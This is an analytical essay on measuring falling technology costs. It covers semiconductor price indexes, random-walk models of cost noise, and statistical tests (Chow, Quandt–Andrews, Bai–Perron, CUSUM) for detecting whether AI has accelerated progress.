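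Engineering data didn't fit that account. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) point out that Intel, the dominant manufacturer, was still shrinking the smallest features on its chips by 30% about every two years, as it had since 1994. Performance was growing more slowly than in the 1990s but still rose by 29% a year between 2004 and 2013. Meanwhile, the average list price of newly introduced chips was falling by 11% a year. Because each year's chips were also better, the price of a given amount of performance must have been falling by more than 11% a year.

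In the early 2000s, Intel cut the list prices of its existing chips as newer ones came out, and every model introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share of models with a cut that soon dropped to about 60% for those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and to about 20% for those from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips, or it may have kept list prices fixed while giving large customers bigger and bigger discounts. Outsiders can't tell which, because Intel doesn't publish what its customers actually pay.

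The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price in the previous period, then averages the changes. Because each comparison involves the same product, improvements in quality can't distort the index. But it picks up technical progress only if that progress lowers the prices of products already on sale.

Suppose a chip sells for $200, and a year later the manufacturer introduces one that is 25% faster at the same price. Each unit of performance now costs 20% less. If the manufacturer cuts the old chip to $160 to keep it competitive, the matched-model index correctly falls by 20%. If the old chip stays at $200 until it is withdrawn, the index doesn't change. It doesn't register the drop later either, because the new chip also stays at $200 until it is replaced.

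*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) reports that Intel introduced its i5-6400 chip in 2015 at $182 and the replacement, the i5-7400, in 2017 at the same price, although the newer chip ran about 11% faster. Price changes on existing models became so rare that only 27% of quarter-to-quarter comparisons between early 2016 and the end of 2019 contained any. The same pattern occurs in cloud computing services and mobile phones.

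A hedonic index avoids the problem by comparing different products and estimating how much of the price difference comes from quality. Byrne and colleagues fitted this equation to Intel's desktop chips for each pair of neighboring years:

ln P = a + b·ln q + d·D

P is a chip's list price and q is its score on a standard set of computing tasks. D is 0 in the earlier year and 1 in the later one. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and a is a constant. d is the change in log price for a chip of given performance, which is what a cost curve should record. For 2009–2010, d was -0.438, a 35% fall in price. Linking the yearly results gives an index for the whole period.

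Byrne and colleagues preferred to use only prices from each chip's first year on the market, because the list prices of older chips could distort the results. If older chips sold at undisclosed discounts, their list prices were too high. If they sold at list price, few people would have bought them, and without sales figures the equation would give those chips too much weight. Byrne and colleagues also tried using all prices, and tried a version that replaced the performance score with seven technical characteristics, such as clock speed (the number of basic steps a chip takes per second) and the number of cores (separate processing units).

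| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer price index (matched-model) | -48% | -26% | -6% |
| Hedonic, performance score, first-year prices | -42% | -46% | -42% |
| Hedonic, performance score, all prices | -40% | -42% | -27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first-year prices | -41% | -18% | -14% |

All the methods agree for the early years, when Intel was still repricing old chips, but they diverge afterward. Processing that cost $100 in 2009 cost about $78 in 2013 according to the producer price index, and about $11 according to the preferred hedonic index.

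The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on its measure of quality, as the last row of the table suggests. After 2004, Intel could no longer raise clock speeds much because the chips overheated, so it improved performance by adding cores and redesigning them. The version based on technical characteristics shows almost no quality improvement in those years, and its quality estimate closely tracks clock speed. Byrne and colleagues reasonably prefer to measure what chips do for their users.

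Their own figure of 42% is also disputable. Adding core count, memory, power use and other features to the performance score reduces the estimated fall for 2009–2013 to roughly 9% a year. The larger equation fits the prices much better, but it also implies, implausibly, that a higher score on single tasks makes a chip cheaper, other things being equal. A simpler check uses Adams and Sawyer's data on a different performance test. The average score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about 10% a year. Part of the gap between 10% and 42% arises because buyers pay disproportionately for speed. In the later years of Byrne and colleagues' data, a chip that was 10% faster typically cost about 28% more, so each gain in performance counts for more in their index than in a simple ratio. The official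 6% was probably too low, but the size of the error depends on how one values a faster chip.

A test for structural breaks on the producer price index would have shown a large slowdown, at least part of which came from Intel's practice of keeping the list prices of old chips fixed. The same practice could hide an acceleration. If AI had doubled the pace of chip design in 2010, each new chip would have improved more on the last, but a matched-model index would have stayed nearly flat because old chips' prices were fixed. If Intel had gone back to cutting those prices, the index would have started falling steeply without any change in the pace of research.

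Chips are relatively well studied, but Coyle and Hampton cite David Byrne's estimate that about 80% of US electronic equipment production is covered by price indexes with little or no research to confirm that they separate quality changes from inflation.

In January 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a hedonic method for desktop microprocessors, which it later extended to server chips. Every quarter it re-estimates the equation and reselects characteristics by how well they predict prices. The new method counts most of the quality improvements that the old one missed, but its estimates are noisy because few chips enter or leave the market in any one quarter. When Adams and Sawyer simulated the method for late 2017, its typical error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with a quarterly price fall of about 1.6%. The switch also created a break in the official series, so measured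 chip prices could fall faster after 2017 simply because the bureau had begun to count improvements that it used to leave out.

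## How noise limits the detection of a faster trend

Even a cost series with a constant unit and a consistent method doesn't fall by the same percentage every year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of solar modules had a drift of -0.10, or about 10% a year, but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.15. If those changes follow a normal distribution, the price rises in about one year in four and falls at least twice as fast as usual in another one in four. A single year's data therefore can't reliably distinguish a doubling of the rate of progress from ordinary variation.

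The number of years needed to tell a new trend from a run of good years depends on how large the noise is and whether its effects last.

### Why a lucky run looks like a new trend

Analysts have usually fitted Moore's law as a straight line with scatter around it. If y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t,

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where μ is the drift and e(t) is that year's random error. In this model an unusually cheap year has no effect on the next one, because cost goes back to the line. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

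y(t) = y(t-1) + μ + n(t)

Here each year's cost starts from wherever the previous year's cost ended up. The random shock n(t) has an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. After t years,

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

so every past shock is still present in the latest cost. If manufacturers switch to a cheaper raw material one year, for instance, they keep using it, and all later costs are lower than they would have been.

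Suppose the drift of solar modules doubles to -0.20. The gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 0.10 a year, reaching 0.40 after four years. That gap would stand out clearly if the noise were only a scatter of 0.15 around a fixed line. In a random walk, however, the noise accumulates, and its standard deviation after n years is K√n, which for solar modules is 0.30 after four years. The gap eventually outgrows the noise because it increases in proportion to n rather than √n, but this takes much longer.

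Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk mainly because it forecasts better on average, especially over short horizons. Most of their series are too short for the standard tests that distinguish the two models. If the costs of some technologies do return to a fixed trend line after a shock, a faster trend would be easier to detect in them than the random walk implies.

The shocks are also not independent, since good years tend to follow good years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond write the shock as

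n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t-1)

where v(t) is a fresh surprise each year and θ measures how much of last year's surprise carries over. The value that fits their forecast errors best is 0.63. A surprise that lowers log cost by 0.10 this year then lowers it by a further 0.063 next year, and neighboring shocks have a correlation of 0.45. Part of this may be an artifact. Many of the figures are averages over a year, and averaging a random walk makes its yearly changes correlated, but only up to about 0.25.

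If a technology has a drift of -0.10, a volatility of 0.10 and independent shocks, the chance that its cost falls at least twice as fast as normal over a given three-year period is about 1 in 24. If the shocks are correlated, with θ at 0.63, the chance is about 1 in 12. Someone who follows a dozen technologies of the second kind should expect to find one that seems to have at least doubled its pace over the past three years, even though its underlying rate has not changed.

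### How the model did on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. For each possible starting year, they calculated a technology's drift from its five latest yearly changes and extended that trend up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They then compared the errors with what the model predicts. With independent shocks, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

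K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate of the drift. The τ represents the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m represents the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster repeats every year. With m = 5, the error in the drift matters more than the new shocks at any horizon beyond five years.

The real errors grew with the horizon about as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks implied. Averaging θ over the individual series gave 0.25, which was still too low to explain the errors. A value of 0.63 matched them at all horizons to within sampling error.

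Those 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would, because many of them cover overlapping years of the same series. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial datasets from the model and repeated the forecasting test on each one. With θ set to 0.63, the real forecast errors were similar to those from a typical artificial dataset.

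The forecasts also improved when they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most the data allowed for a fair number of technologies. The improvement was about as large as expected if drifts stay constant. This supports using the long-run drift as the baseline for a test, since old data would be misleading if the drift kept changing.

The solar forecast shows how much error this noise allows. From $0.82 a watt in 2013, a drift of -0.10 would bring modules to about $0.15 by 2030. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. Because their forecast is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, it also implies a chance of about 5% that the price would be below 3 cents, roughly the level that a doubled drift would produce. So prices could fall at twice the expected rate for 17 years without any break in the trend, either by chance or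 because the original estimate of the drift was wrong.

### Faster technologies are noisier

It might seem best to watch the technologies that improve fastest, since doubling a large drift produces a large change. But Farmer and Lafond found that these technologies are also the most volatile. Across the 53 series, the best-fitting straight line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76·|μ|

and it accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. A technology on this line with a drift of -0.05 has a volatility of 0.058, while one with a drift of -0.50 has a volatility of 0.40. The second technology improves ten times as fast but is also seven times as noisy, so most of the advantage disappears. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

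Individual technologies can lie far from the line. Transistors have a volatility of 0.24, below the 0.40 the line predicts at their drift of -0.50, while solar modules have a volatility of 0.15, above the predicted 0.096. A faster trend is easier to detect when the ratio of volatility to drift is lower, and the ratio for transistors is about a third of that for solar modules.

### The shortest delay to expect

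Farmer and Lafond focused on forecasting and did not calculate how long a change in drift would take to detect. The delays below are rough calculations based on their estimates, not published results.

The easiest case is one where an observer knows when the break happened and has so much earlier data that the old drift and the volatility are not in doubt. Suppose also that the drift changes by δ all at once and that the shocks are independent. The average of the n yearly changes since the break then has a standard error of K/√n. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the test should report a break only if this average is at least 1.645 standard errors below the old drift. To catch a real change 80% of the time, the new drift has to lie another 0.842 standard errors below that threshold. Adding the two numbers gives δ = 2.49·K/√n, or

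n = (2.49·K/δ)²

This is a special case of the textbook rule for testing an average, which Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean* gives. It applies when testing only for faster progress. Testing for a slowdown as well requires the two-sided version in Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and makes every delay about 27% longer.

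Correlated shocks lengthen the delay further, because two good years in a row count as less evidence when one tends to bring the other. They multiply n by

(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

Lafond and colleagues derived this factor for the variance of long-range forecast errors, but it also applies to the average change since a break. At θ = 0.63, it is about 1.9. For delays of only two or three years, the factor is slightly too high.

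The table gives the delay in detecting a doubling of the drift. The values for primary aluminum come from Lafond and colleagues, who report more decimal places, and those for the other named technologies come from Farmer and Lafond. The "typical technology" lies exactly on the line that relates volatility to drift.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Years to detect a doubling, independent shocks | Years to detect a doubling, correlated shocks |
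|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | -0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| DRAM memory chips | -0.45 | 0.38 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Typical technology | -0.10 | 0.096 | 6 | 11 |
| Solar modules | -0.10 | 0.15 | 14 | 26 |
| Primary aluminum | -0.022 | 0.080 | 82 | 155 |

If the drift of solar modules doubled at the start of 2027, this test would need data up to about 2041 with independent shocks, or 2053 with correlated ones. It could detect the break sooner by chance. The probability that it would do so within five years is 44% with independent shocks and 29% with correlated ones.

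Small differences in the inputs affect the delay a good deal because the formula squares the inputs. With a longer solar series, Lafond and colleagues estimated a drift of -0.121 and a volatility of 0.153. Those values reduce the delay to 10 years with independent shocks and 19 with correlated ones.

A doubling is also a large effect. If progress becomes only 1.3 times as fast, δ is 0.3 times the old drift instead of equal to it, and detection takes about (1/0.3)², or 11, times as long. The next table also includes Benjamin Jones's multiples of 1.44, for AI that is infinitely productive at half of the research tasks that machines already do, and 2.25, for AI that is infinitely productive at all of them. All the delays allow for correlated shocks.

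| Progress becomes | Transistors | DRAM | Typical technology | Solar modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 30 years | 93 years | 120 years | 294 years |
| 1.44 times as fast | 14 years | 43 years | 56 years | 137 years |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 11 years | 26 years |
| 2.25 times as fast | 1.7 years | 5.4 years | 7 years | 17 years |

A delay of 294 years means the test wouldn't work. No product stays comparable for that long, and the random walk is untested over such periods. Lunsford and West (2024) checked several forecasting models on long yearly records of ten macroeconomic variables. For variables that don't return to a fixed level or trend, a random walk gave reasonably accurate ranges 10 and 25 years ahead, but no model did so at 50 years.

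The delays in the table also assume that research causes the whole fall in cost. If it causes only half, detection takes four times as long.

### What the best case leaves out

Real series don't have unlimited history. With m yearly changes before the break, the old drift has a standard error of K/√m, and no amount of later data will reduce it. If n₀ is the delay with unlimited history, the actual delay is

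n = n₀·m/(m - n₀)

Estimating the old trend from the 33 yearly changes in Farmer and Lafond's solar series, instead of knowing it exactly, raises the delay in detecting a doubling from 14 years to 24 if shocks are independent. If they are correlated, the delay rises from 26 years to more than 130. When the number of past changes, m, is smaller than the delay with a known trend, n₀, the test never reaches 80% power. Half of the 53 series have at most 14 yearly changes. For the typical technology in the table, 14 changes are enough to reach that power eventually, but with correlated shocks the delay grows from 11 years to 48.

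Better record-keeping can help only from now on. INET Oxford, the research institute where Lafond works, plans to publish a data resource on technological change through Our World in Data. It will cover the energy transition and the spread and performance of AI. Data series that start now will need a decade or more of data to provide a usable baseline, and if AI is already speeding up research, that baseline will include some of its effect.

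The formula also assumes that the whole change happens at once, but manufacturers usually take years to adopt a new process. If the drift of solar modules moved evenly from -0.10 to -0.20 over ten years, the same test would take about 23 years instead of 14, even with independent shocks and unlimited history.

A faster trend could also be noisier. The relation between drift and volatility comes from comparing different technologies, so it may not hold for a single technology that speeds up. But if faster improvement amplifies fluctuations, the volatility of a typical technology would rise from 0.096 to 0.172 when its drift doubled from -0.10 to -0.20. Detecting the change would then take about 9 years instead of 6 with independent shocks, and 17 instead of 11 with correlated ones.

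An observer who doesn't know the date of the break, or who repeats the test every year, needs stronger evidence still.

### What would shorten the delay

Checking prices more often hardly helps if they follow a random walk. The average yearly change over a period equals the total change divided by the number of years, so, as Farmer and Lafond note, only the first and last points are needed to calculate it. Compared with a yearly observation, a quarterly one contains a quarter of the change in drift and half of the noise. The test therefore needs four times as many observations, and since quarterly data provides four times as many per year, it takes exactly as long.

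Quarterly data are still useful for estimating volatility, because that estimate becomes more precise with more observations. They can also average out errors that affect a single reading, such as an unrepresentative sample of sellers in one month. They usually come out sooner too, sometimes by most of a year. But they don't reduce the shocks that accumulate in the cost itself.

Reducing those shocks helps much more, because halving the volatility cuts the delay to a quarter. For solar modules, an analyst could detect a doubling in 3.5 years with independent shocks, or 7 with correlated ones, if the volatility were 0.075. Some of the noise in prices comes from raw materials and profit margins, which an analyst could subtract with good data on both. Production figures help little. When Lafond and colleagues used Wright's law to account for cumulative production, the unexplained volatility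 of DRAM fell only from 0.383 to 0.380, and that of solar modules from 0.153 to 0.145, which would shorten the delay for solar modules by about a tenth.

The observer can also detect a faster trend sooner by accepting weaker evidence. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the delay for solar modules from 14 years to 6 if shocks are independent, or from 26 to 12 if they are correlated. The higher rate may be acceptable if an alarm merely prompts someone to look more closely at battery laboratories, but it would be a poor basis for costly policy. Pooling data from many technologies can also shorten the delay, without raising the false alarm rate, provided their shocks are not too closely related.

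The amount of correlation to allow for is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond use one value of θ for every technology because the series are too short for reliable individual estimates, though they expect the true values to differ. The estimate for solar modules alone is 0.05, which would put the delay at 15 years rather than 26. Lafond and colleagues use an average of 0.23 in their solar forecast based on Moore's law, and at that value the delay is 20 years. They also estimated the correlation from the forecast errors of Wright's law. This gave about 0.4, but the estimate changed with the amount of history and the forecast horizon, which they took as a sign that the model was missing something.

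Structural breaks may be part of what is missing, since Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks in their data separately. A break causes errors in forecasts from the old trend, so a θ chosen to match the forecast errors may partly reflect old breaks rather than correlated noise. A break in the historical data also inflates the estimated volatility. If breaks were common, the true noise is smaller than the table assumes, and a change in drift would be detectable somewhat sooner. But trends would then also have changed more often before AI could have been the cause, so a detected break would be weaker evidence that AI was responsible.

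## Tests for a break, after the fact and as data arrive

The delays calculated so far are for an observer who knows when the trend may have changed, but that date is usually unknown. Searching a whole record for the most likely date raises the chance of finding a break that isn't real, and so does repeating a test every year. Retrospective tests correct for the search, and monitoring schemes for the repeated testing.

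### From one date to every date

The economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date in 1960. For a cost curve, it works on the yearly changes in log cost. The analyst first fits one drift to the whole record, squares each year's deviation from it and adds up the squares. Call this sum S₀. The analyst then fits one drift to the years before the date and another to the years after it, which gives a smaller sum, S₁. With T yearly changes, the test statistic is

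F = (S₀ - S₁) / (S₁/(T - 2))

A model with two drifts always fits at least as well as a model with one, so a better fit is evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. If the drift never changed, the F statistic would exceed about 3.8 in only 5% of long records.

That threshold holds only if the date comes from outside the data. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the 1974 oil shock as an example of how easily this condition fails. Economists "know" that the shock coincided with a slowdown in many countries, but they know this because they saw output slow afterward, so the usual theory doesn't apply when testing whether the shock had an effect. An analyst who picks 2023 as the date AI began to help battery research has the same problem if they got the year from looking at battery prices.

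In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating F for every possible break date and keeping the largest value, which avoids having to choose a date. Economists made little use of the method for three decades, because nobody had worked out how large that value tends to be when there is no break. Donald Andrews did so in 1993. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives corrected thresholds. For a change in one parameter, the 5% threshold is 8.68 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record. With a threshold of 7.12, nearly twice the threshold for a single date, a search would still find a false break one time in ten.

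Suppose a technology's log cost changes by -0.04, -0.18, -0.02, -0.15, -0.09, -0.17, -0.05, -0.24, -0.11, -0.30, -0.14 and -0.21 in 12 successive years. The first seven changes average -0.10 and the last five average -0.20, so the drift doubles after year 7. Excluding possible break dates in the first and last 15% of the series means keeping at least two changes on either side of the break.

| Break after year | Average change before | Average change after | F |
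|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -0.110 | -0.148 | 0.31 |
| 3 | -0.080 | -0.162 | 2.39 |
| 4 | -0.098 | -0.164 | 1.74 |
| 5 | -0.096 | -0.174 | 2.93 |
| 6 | -0.108 | -0.175 | 2.03 |
| 7 | -0.100 | -0.200 | 5.86 |
| 8 | -0.118 | -0.190 | 2.16 |
| 9 | -0.117 | -0.217 | 3.98 |
| 10 | -0.135 | -0.175 | 0.35 |

The search finds the right date, year 7, where S₀ is 0.0790 and S₁ is 0.0498, which gives an F of 5.86. If the analyst had named year 7 in advance, this result would have been significant, even against the stricter threshold of 4.96 for a single date with only 12 observations. Because the analyst searched for the date, the threshold is 8.68, and probably higher still with so few observations. The test therefore doesn't detect a break, even though the drift doubled and the data show exactly that.

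Leaving out 15% at each end of a 30-year record excludes four and a half years, so the test can't place a break in the most recent four years, which matters a good deal for a warning. An analyst can instead leave out only 5% at each end, but this raises the threshold to 9.71 and leaves one or two observations for estimating the new drift. Some tests search right up to the ends, but Casini and Perron (2018), in their review of the field, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, judge that these usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

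The date of a break can be uncertain even when the break is significant. In the invented series, the second-best fit puts the break at year 9, which is two years off. Waiting for more data doesn't solve this, because only observations near the break help date it. As Casini and Perron explain, a longer record narrows down the date as a fraction of the record but not in years. They also report that the usual confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small, while the most reliable alternative can produce intervals that cover the whole sample. This uncertainty weakens any argument that AI must be the cause because the timing fits. If laboratory records lead analysts to expect a faster fall in battery costs around 2031, a break dated only to somewhere between 2027 and 2035 would neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

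### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss both breaks when there are two. Suppose AI-designed materials double the rate at which a technology gets cheaper, and ten years later the easy gains run out and the old rate returns. Wherever the analyst splits the record, at least one side mixes fast years with slow ones, so the average rates on the two sides differ less than the true fast and slow rates do.

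Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard procedure for this situation. It starts with a double maximum test of whether the record contains any break. The analyst finds the best single break, the best pair, the best three and so on up to some limit, usually five, and takes the largest of the resulting statistics. If the result is significant, the analyst divides the record at the best break and searches each part for another, continuing until no part contains a significant one. Economists have used the procedure to find breaks in chip prices in the mid-1990s and in 2001.

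Casini and Perron recommend starting with the double maximum test, because an analyst who first tests for a single break may find nothing in a record that speeds up and then slows down again, and stop there. They report that the double maximum test has nearly as much power as a test that specifies the correct number of breaks in advance.

Segmented regression takes a different approach and treats the number of breaks as a question of which model to prefer. Every extra break improves the fit, so the analyst charges a penalty for it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

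BIC = T·ln(S/T) + k·ln(T)

where S is the sum of squared deviations, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and the model with the lowest BIC wins. In the invented series, the break after year 7 lowers the first term by 5.53. It adds two quantities, a second drift and a date, for a penalty of 2·ln(12), or 4.97. BIC therefore prefers the model with a break, though narrowly, while the Quandt–Andrews search doesn't find one.

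The two methods disagree because one is stricter than the other. With 12 observations, BIC selects a break whenever F is above about 5.1. It isn't set to a particular false alarm rate, and it is the more lenient method in short records. In the simulations that Casini and Perron cite, Bai and Perron's procedure estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did. The stricter test is the better choice for a public claim that a technology has sped up, but BIC is good enough for deciding which technologies to examine more closely.

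### Breaks in series that have none

The tests so far use yearly changes. For most cost data, it is a bad mistake to fit lines to the logarithm of cost itself and look for a bend, even though this seems more natural because it is how people read a chart.

Tests for a bend in a line usually assume that cost scatters around the line. In a random walk, a few lucky years lower all later costs, so a line with a bend can fit the record far better than a straight one. Statisticians call such a series integrated, or say that it has a unit root. The name comes from the equation

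y(t) = a + b·t + ρ·y(t-1) + n(t)

where y(t) is log cost and n(t) is the year's shock. If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of any gap from the trend line closes each year. If ρ is exactly 1, the gap never closes.

Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, showed by simulation that a search for the break date in a wandering series tends to find a break near the middle of the record even when there is none. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved this mathematically. A wandering series usually spends one half of the record higher than the other, so a cut near the middle explains the most variation.

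Penalizing extra breaks does not prevent false detections. In *Spurious number of breaks*, Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) applied BIC (the Schwarz criterion) to integrated series without breaks and found that it selects too many. They suggest that the criterion may also approximate what a person would infer from looking at a graph, which is a good reason to distrust bends that seem obvious on a chart of falling costs.

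Testing for a bend as if the noise were scatter around a line often gives false positives when costs follow a random walk with constant drift and independent shocks. In a rough calculation that fits a line with a possible bend at the midpoint and tests the bend at the 5% level, false bends appear about half the time with 15 yearly costs, nearly two times in three with 30, and about three times in four with 60. Half of these false bends are accelerations. More data makes the problem worse, because a longer random walk wanders further from any line.

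An analyst should test for a unit root before looking for a break. The usual choice is the Dickey–Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is ρ = 1. Failing to reject that hypothesis proves little in a short series, because 15 yearly values are hardly enough to distinguish a ρ of 0.8 from a ρ of 1. A real bend can also be mistaken for a unit root, because a series that follows one line and then another looks like a series that never returns to its line.

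If the analyst can't rule out a unit root, the safe course is to test the yearly changes. Taking differences turns a random walk with drift into independent shocks around an average, and a change of slope into a change in that average, which the Chow and Quandt–Andrews tests can test for. This loses some power if costs do return to a trend line, because an unusually cheap year then produces a large fall followed by a small one, and a test that treats the two as independent overestimates the noise.

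Other tests for a change in slope work in either case. One, by David Harvey and his colleagues, calculates one statistic for the levels and another for the changes, and weights them according to which description suits the data. Another, by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, estimates ρ and sets it to 1 whenever the estimate is close to 1. Casini and Perron report that the Perron–Yabu test has more power overall. It is probably the best retrospective test for a single cost series of 30 years or more. Half of Farmer and Lafond's series have 15 or fewer points, which is too few for any test to have much power.

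Yearly changes can still be correlated after differencing. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warns that positive autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years, is easy to mistake for a shift in the mean. With the correlation that fits Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the average over a long period has about 1.9 times the variance it would have without correlation. Dividing the 5.86 from the invented series by 1.9 gives 3.1, which isn't significant even for a date fixed in advance.

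*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes two remedies for correlated noise. An analyst can include the correlation in the model used to search for breaks, or remove it first by replacing each observation with the error in forecasting it from earlier ones. Both require an estimate of the correlation, which a real break distorts. Five fast years after seven slow ones look like correlated noise, so an analyst who corrects for all the correlation in the record may also remove the acceleration.

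### Why a yearly retest gives false alarms

Climate scientists have faced much the same problem with global temperature. With data up to 2023, Claudie Beaulieu and her colleagues concluded that a recent surge in warming was not yet detectable. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) examines when an acceleration becomes detectable by repeating the tests on longer and longer stretches of the record, correcting for the number of tests. It fits curves that steepen gradually, including a quadratic and one proportional to t·log(t). Such curves would also suit the gradual acceleration that would follow if AI made research effort grow faster year after year.

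A test repeated as data arrive needs a correction for the repeated attempts. Suppose someone starts watching a cost series in 2027 and tests each January, at the 5% level, whether the average change since then differs from the old drift. Without the correction, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) showed that it eventually reaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

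The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm. After n years, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of K√n, where K is the volatility, and the repeated test raises an alarm when the noise exceeds about twice that. But the peaks of a random walk grow like K·√(2n·ln(ln n)), slightly faster than √n. The ratio of the two grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the noise eventually crosses any fixed multiple of K√n.

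Chu and colleagues' remedy is a threshold that rises over time, fast enough to keep the total chance of ever raising a false alarm near a chosen level, such as 5%. They worked out two versions. In the fluctuation procedure, the observer keeps re-estimating the drift and compares it with the historical estimate. In the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, the observer adds up the forecast errors since monitoring began. A break 20 years into the monitoring takes longer to detect than an early one, because the sum already contains 20 years of noise and the threshold has been rising all that time.

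### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page had suggested another scheme in 1954, for inspecting factory output. It never promises to avoid false alarms forever. Instead, the observer chooses how often they may occur, and the scheme discards old evidence that points against a break. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it in a form that takes one line to update:

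W(n) = max(0, W(n-1) + ℓ(n))

W starts at zero, and the observer raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold b. The term ℓ(n) is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable this year's change is under the new drift than under the old one. If the changes follow a normal distribution,

ℓ(n) = (δ/K²)·(f(n) - m)

where f(n) is this year's fall in log cost, δ is the size of the change in drift that the observer is looking for, and m is the point halfway between the old yearly fall and the new one. A fall larger than m counts as evidence for a break, and a smaller one counts against it. Since W can't go below zero, ten slow years before the break don't have to be made up for afterward.

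In the invented series, the old fall is 0.10, the doubled fall is 0.20, and m is 0.15. The volatility within each part is about 0.07. W never rises above 0.7 in the first seven years. The table shows W from year 6.

| Year | Fall in log cost | ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.05 | -2.04 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 9 | 0.11 | -0.82 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.06 | 4.08 |
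| 11 | 0.14 | -0.20 | 3.88 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 1.22 | 5.10 |

A threshold of about 3.0 would produce one false alarm a century on average, and W crosses it in year 10, three years after the break. The retrospective search didn't find the same break with 12 years of data. The CUSUM does better here partly because the example assumes the old drift, the volatility and the size of the change are known, while the search had to estimate them or do without them. The CUSUM's standard for false alarms is also looser, since one a century means a chance of a little under 10% in any given decade.

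Xie and colleagues use a simulated series to show the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and after observation 500 the average rises by 0.1, too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but in this series it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

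### What a lower false alarm rate costs

After a break, W rises each year by δ²/(2K²) on average. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, and it measures how much evidence one observation supplies. For solar modules, with a volatility of 0.15 and a drift that goes from -0.10 to -0.20, it is 0.22 a year. Reaching a threshold b therefore takes about b divided by this amount. The average time between false alarms, γ, grows like e^b, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. So b is roughly ln(γ), and

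delay ≈ 2K²·ln(γ)/δ²

At a rate of one false alarm per century, ln(γ) is 4.6. The formula then gives a delay of about 21 years for solar modules and 8 to 9 years for a typical technology with the same drift and a volatility of 0.096.

When false alarms have to be very rare, no other scheme could improve on this by much. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging schemes by their longest average delay, over all possible break dates and all possible earlier data, for a given average time γ between false alarms. He proved that Page's CUSUM approaches the best possible result as γ grows, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. Later work found that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for any γ. Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it uses the most misleading data possible before the break. But *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*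 (2026) gives the same lower limit on the delay, ln(γ) divided by the divergence, for a milder criterion that averages over the earlier data.

The formula overstates the risk of false alarms when they are as frequent as one a century, which isn't very rare by the standards of this theory. A threshold of 4.6 would cause a false alarm in the solar series only about once in 950 years. A threshold of 2.5 is enough to limit false alarms to one a century, and W reaches it in half the time it takes to reach 4.6. The closer estimates below come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which allows for W moving in yearly jumps.

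| One false alarm every | Solar modules, simple formula | Solar modules, closer estimate | Typical technology, simple formula | Typical technology, closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 13 years | 5 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 100 years | 21 years | 10 years | 8–9 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 years | 31 years | 20 years | 13 years | 10 years |

The CUSUM delays, including the ten years for solar modules, are averages, and in many cases detection takes longer. They don't contradict the 14 years for the test with a known break date, which is how long a single test at the 5% level needed to catch 80% of breaks.

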